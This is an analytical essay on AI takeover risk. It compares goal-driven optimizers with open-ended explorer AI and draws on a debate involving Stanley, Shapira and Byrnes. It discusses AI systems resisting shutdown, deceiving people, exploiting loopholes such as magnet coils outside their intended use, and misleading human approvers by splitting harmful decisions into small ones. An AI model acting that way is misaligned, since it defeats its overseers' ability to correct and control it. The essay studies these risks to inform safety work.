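The robot needs no special skill to win because its world contains only one person, who is defenceless. In the real world, the AI would have to beat people who already control the armies, the power stations and the off switches. Beating them may require superhuman planning, but we can't tell from the argument how much.

An AI that gets only one chance would need to be very reliable. If a plan has 20 stages and each has a 90% chance of working, the whole plan works about 12% of the time. At 99% per stage, it works 82% of the time. A backgammon player with a small advantage can lose single games and still win a long match, but an AI that people catch early may not get another chance.

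However, people would have to stop every takeover attempt. If 100 AI systems each had an independent 1% chance of taking over, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since people could learn from the failures, but only if they noticed them and acted on them.

An AI might also win without planning better than people. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, told Shapira that if human-level AI is possible, so are a million copies that run a hundred times faster and share their thoughts directly. Each copy would do a year's thinking in under four days. Stanley's doubts about how much planning can improve don't rule this out. Slow experiments would still hold the copies back, and Barak and Edelman would add that people could use fast AI tools of their own. Byrnes says he doesn't know what taking over the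 world would require.

The advantage an AI needs also depends on how much control people have already given it. An AI that starts with one rented server has to outwit a great many people to gain control of a country's electricity, while one that the grid operator has already put in charge of the grid has much less planning to do.

### Interests instead of goals

Stanley doesn't expect instrumental convergence because he thinks a superintelligence would have interests rather than goals. Shapira asked what would happen if it found going to Pluto interesting, and suggested it might enslave humanity to get there. Stanley replied that it would have many other interests, so taking an extreme action for one would mean giving up much of what it could pursue instead.

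This is a good reason not to devote everything to one interest. Someone who loves orchids, chess and cooking won't spend her life savings on a single orchid, because she would have nothing left for chess or cooking. But she would welcome a bigger salary, which would pay for all three. Opportunity cost discourages an explorer from using all its resources on Pluto, but not from acquiring more.

A reviewer of the debate similarly objected that an open-ended superintelligence would presumably try to gather resources for its explorations and avoid being shut down. Stanley's own example of a superintelligence that wanted half of the available resources for an enormous particle accelerator supports this objection.

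An explorer may even have a more lasting reason to keep running than a system with a modest goal. A robot that only has to fetch coffee is done once it delivers the cup. Shapira used to expect that even small tasks would push a capable AI toward extreme optimization, but he now says he has changed his mind somewhat because coding agents do hours of useful work and then wait for the next instruction. An explorer always has more to explore, so a shutdown would always interrupt its goal.

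Stanley could reply that an explorer chooses only its next step and doesn't look far enough ahead to foresee a shutdown and try to prevent one. That is true of novelty search, which does nothing to stop anyone from closing the program. But a system that builds particle accelerators has to plan years ahead, and it would need very little foresight to see that it can't explore without power.

An explorer might also keep people around because they are interesting, a reason that a machine built only to make paperclips would not have. That interest would give people limited protection, since biologists find mice interesting but still experiment on them and kill them.

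### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

Byrnes agrees with Stanley that open-ended invention sets humans apart, but he draws the opposite conclusion about goals. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that a superintelligence would lie and steal whenever this benefited it, and would not care whether anyone lived. He expects this "by default", unless somebody invents a way to prevent it.

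He told Shapira that only two ways of making good decisions have scaled in practice to fairly powerful systems. One is imitation. A language model learns to predict what a person would write next, then writes it, so it picks up many human habits, including kindness. The other is consequentialism, choosing actions by their results. People do this when they avoid a hot stove after burning a hand on it, or when they foresee the burn and put on oven gloves.

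Byrnes then imagines sealing an AI in a data centre for a hundred years to invent new fields of knowledge. It can't learn these fields by imitation, because nobody has written about them. It has to produce its own ideas, change itself to incorporate the good ones, and build on them. It must choose which ideas to keep by their results, and he expects it to get steadily worse if it chooses any other way. But the longer it selects by results, the more it overwrites the kindness it learned from people.

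He thinks today's models are nice because they still get most of their ability from imitation. As evidence, he cites research in which a base model could usually find a trained model's answer within a thousand attempts. By Yudkowsky's measure, that training therefore added about 10 bits of optimization, while learning from text adds hundreds or thousands.

A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* replied that developers keep increasing the share of reinforcement learning, so older measurements may soon be out of date. The commenter also suggested that models built on human imitation might become consequentialists with human-like goals. Byrnes accepts that developers can add a little reinforcement learning without doing much damage, but he doubts that the models' kindness would survive a century of self-modification, and nobody has tested anything like that.

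Byrnes's argument also has to show that an AI that selects ideas by their results would be ruthless toward people. AlphaZero learned entirely from winning and losing, but all it could do was make moves in a game. A system that keeps whatever proofs pass a checker has no reason to harm anyone, unless doing so would help it produce more proofs. The argument is much stronger for an AI that runs a company, because its results depend on customers, rivals and regulators, and deceiving them might improve those results.

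Mathematics is also an awkward example for Byrnes. He says mathematicians built the subject with almost no feedback from the world, going by what made sense to them. Stanley would say they followed what was interesting. Byrnes thinks this ability also comes from consequentialist machinery in the brain, but he won't give details because he doesn't want to help anyone build an AI that works this way. If finding an idea satisfying counts as a consequence, then Stanley's explorer is a consequentialist too. But an agent that seeks satisfying ideas needn't be ruthless, so Byrnes needs a narrower meaning of "consequentialist" for his prediction to follow.

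Byrnes puts the chance of catastrophe at about 90%, though he says the number needs many caveats. He doesn't think ruthlessness is inevitable, since human brains also learn from rewards and plan ahead, and most people aren't sociopaths. He studies how human social instincts work in the hope of giving AI systems something similar.

### What could go wrong with an explorer?

Researchers who work on open-endedness have worried about its safety for years. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, asked whether people can predictably control a system's creativity and still benefit from it. If people specify exactly what a system should make, they know what they will get, but they won't get anything they hadn't thought of.

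*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) tries to derive the problem from Hughes and colleagues' novelty condition, under which some later artifact is always harder to predict. If people can't predict what a system will produce, they can't predict whether it will be safe. They can at least expect an ordinary reinforcement learner to do things that earn a high reward.

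The derivation shows less than it seems to, because that condition describes an observer who stops learning. Under the learnability condition, an observer who keeps studying the system gets better at predicting it. The derivation therefore implies that a safety test from last year may not cover what the system does now, but not that a careful overseer will always fall behind. Novel artifacts also aren't necessarily dangerous.

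Changing goals are a more serious problem. Sheth and colleagues point out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people enjoy sugar and use contraception. An open-ended process could likewise produce a system with goals its designers never selected for, and those goals could keep changing. Another version of their paper, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), concludes that alignment is a different problem for such systems because nobody has written their values down as an objective. Developers therefore have no single formula to edit if they want to correct those values.

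Systems that are each safe on their own can also be dangerous together. Sheth and colleagues describe agents that don't want to harm anyone but end up in a situation that forces them to. For example, two delivery companies might both prefer to drive safely, but if customers always choose the faster one, neither can slow down without losing customers.

Hughes and colleagues argue that people have to understand what an open-ended system makes for it to be both safe and useful. If nobody can follow its creations, they say, the system is no longer learnable, and so no longer open-ended for people. But it can keep running after it stops meeting the definition, and it is then more dangerous, just as a chemical plant is more dangerous once nobody understands it.

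They also worry about how fast society can adapt. Each new technology might be harmless by itself and still arrive before anyone has written rules for the last one. They want safety measures that improve in response to new problems, since no one can list those problems beforehand. This approach works for problems that people survive and can study afterwards.

### When a surprise is a loophole

Like explorers, systems with a fixed objective can surprise people. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories in which AI systems did something their developers hadn't expected. Many of these systems had a fixed objective, and the same kind of search led to both discoveries and failures.

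In one story, researchers trained a neural network to control the magnets in an experimental fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the reactor's physicists had doubted was possible. But it did this partly with coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, and the strain could have broken the machine. The physicists asked the researchers never to use that strategy again. Once the network could no longer use those coils, it learned to control the plasma safely.

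In another case, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that designed experiments with entangled photons, which are particles of light whose properties are linked. He gave it two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons linked in three ways, so he expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. When he came back a week later, the program had found a design with ten. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair, but in the program's design either crystal could produce all four photons, and which crystal did so became another way to link them. Physicists later used the idea to connect experiments like these with the mathematics of networks.

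Both programs broke a limit that people had assumed but had not built into the program. Krenn's limit was a mistake, while the limit on the coils protected an expensive machine, and neither program had information that would distinguish the two cases. Dharna and colleagues want systems that can "transcend our expectations without escaping our intentions", but in both cases people had to examine the result to learn whether the program had exceeded their expectations or violated their intentions.

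The stories show that this happens with many kinds of algorithm. In the 1990s, for example, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that moved fast, and got tall, rigid ones that simply fell over. We can't tell from the stories how often it happens, because researchers remember and share the most surprising cases.

Dharna and colleagues connect this with Stanley and Lehman's book and suggest that better objectives may not be enough, since strict obedience to any objective could also prevent discoveries. But giving up objectives doesn't remove the problem, because any rule for deciding what to keep, including one that favours novelty, can reward something nobody wanted. When Lehman and Stanley removed the maze's outer walls, for example, novelty search rewarded robots for wandering off into empty space.

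### Which safeguards would help?

People who fear an optimizer with the wrong goal want to get the goal right before the system becomes powerful, or not build it at all, which is why Shapira supports a halt. People who fear an explorer can't rely on a goal set at the start, so they put more weight on watching the system while it runs.

| Safeguard | Against an optimizer with the wrong goal | Against an open-ended explorer |
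|---|---|---|
| Getting the goal right | Removes the source of the danger | Helps less, because its interests change |
| Testing before release | Helps if the test reveals the goal and the goal stays fixed | Covers only what the system does at the time |
| Limiting resources and access | Makes a takeover harder | Slows exploration and makes accidents smaller |
| Human approval of large decisions | Works if the system can't mislead the people who approve | Works if people understand what they are approving |

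Limits on resources help in both cases, which makes them a good choice for anyone who isn't sure which kind of system to expect. For explorers, Sheth and colleagues also suggest a "complexity budget", which would keep a system from producing things faster than people can understand them, and a limit on how far it can explore from behaviour that people know is safe. If that distance is measured from the system's latest behaviour instead of a fixed starting point, many small steps could take it far from anything known to be safe. They also suggest simulating risky actions before allowing them in the real world, though a simulation can leave out dangers that nobody foresaw.

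Sheth and colleagues think an open-ended system can't be safe, fast and highly novel at the same time. A drug company would have to accept slower discovery, while a video game studio could accept more risk. They don't prove that the three always conflict, and the conflict is much weaker where results are easy to check. A proof checker can confirm thousands of new proofs quickly, but a drug company may need years to learn whether one new drug is safe. The trade-off is worst in fields where mistakes hurt people and take longest to show up.

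Stanley himself also suggested human approval, though tentatively. He first proposed studying how institutions have controlled human inventiveness in the past. When Shapira pressed him for a policy, he said people should sign off on big decisions, probably forever. Under that policy, the superintelligence would have to ask permission before building its giant accelerator.

This proposal suits an explorer better than a hostile planner, which could present a harmful decision as harmless or split it into many small ones. But Stanley's theory creates a problem for his proposal, because if nobody can tell which stepping stones will lead to something important, reviewers can't tell which small decisions will have large consequences. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission with equipment that fitted on a table, and a committee that reviewed only large projects would not have looked at their work.

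Stanley could answer that people can recognize a dangerous invention once they are close to it. The committee would have missed the fission experiment but noticed the factories that enriched uranium for the bomb. That answer works when a discovery needs a huge, visible project before it can hurt anyone, but it works less well for software, which people can copy and run anywhere within minutes of its discovery.
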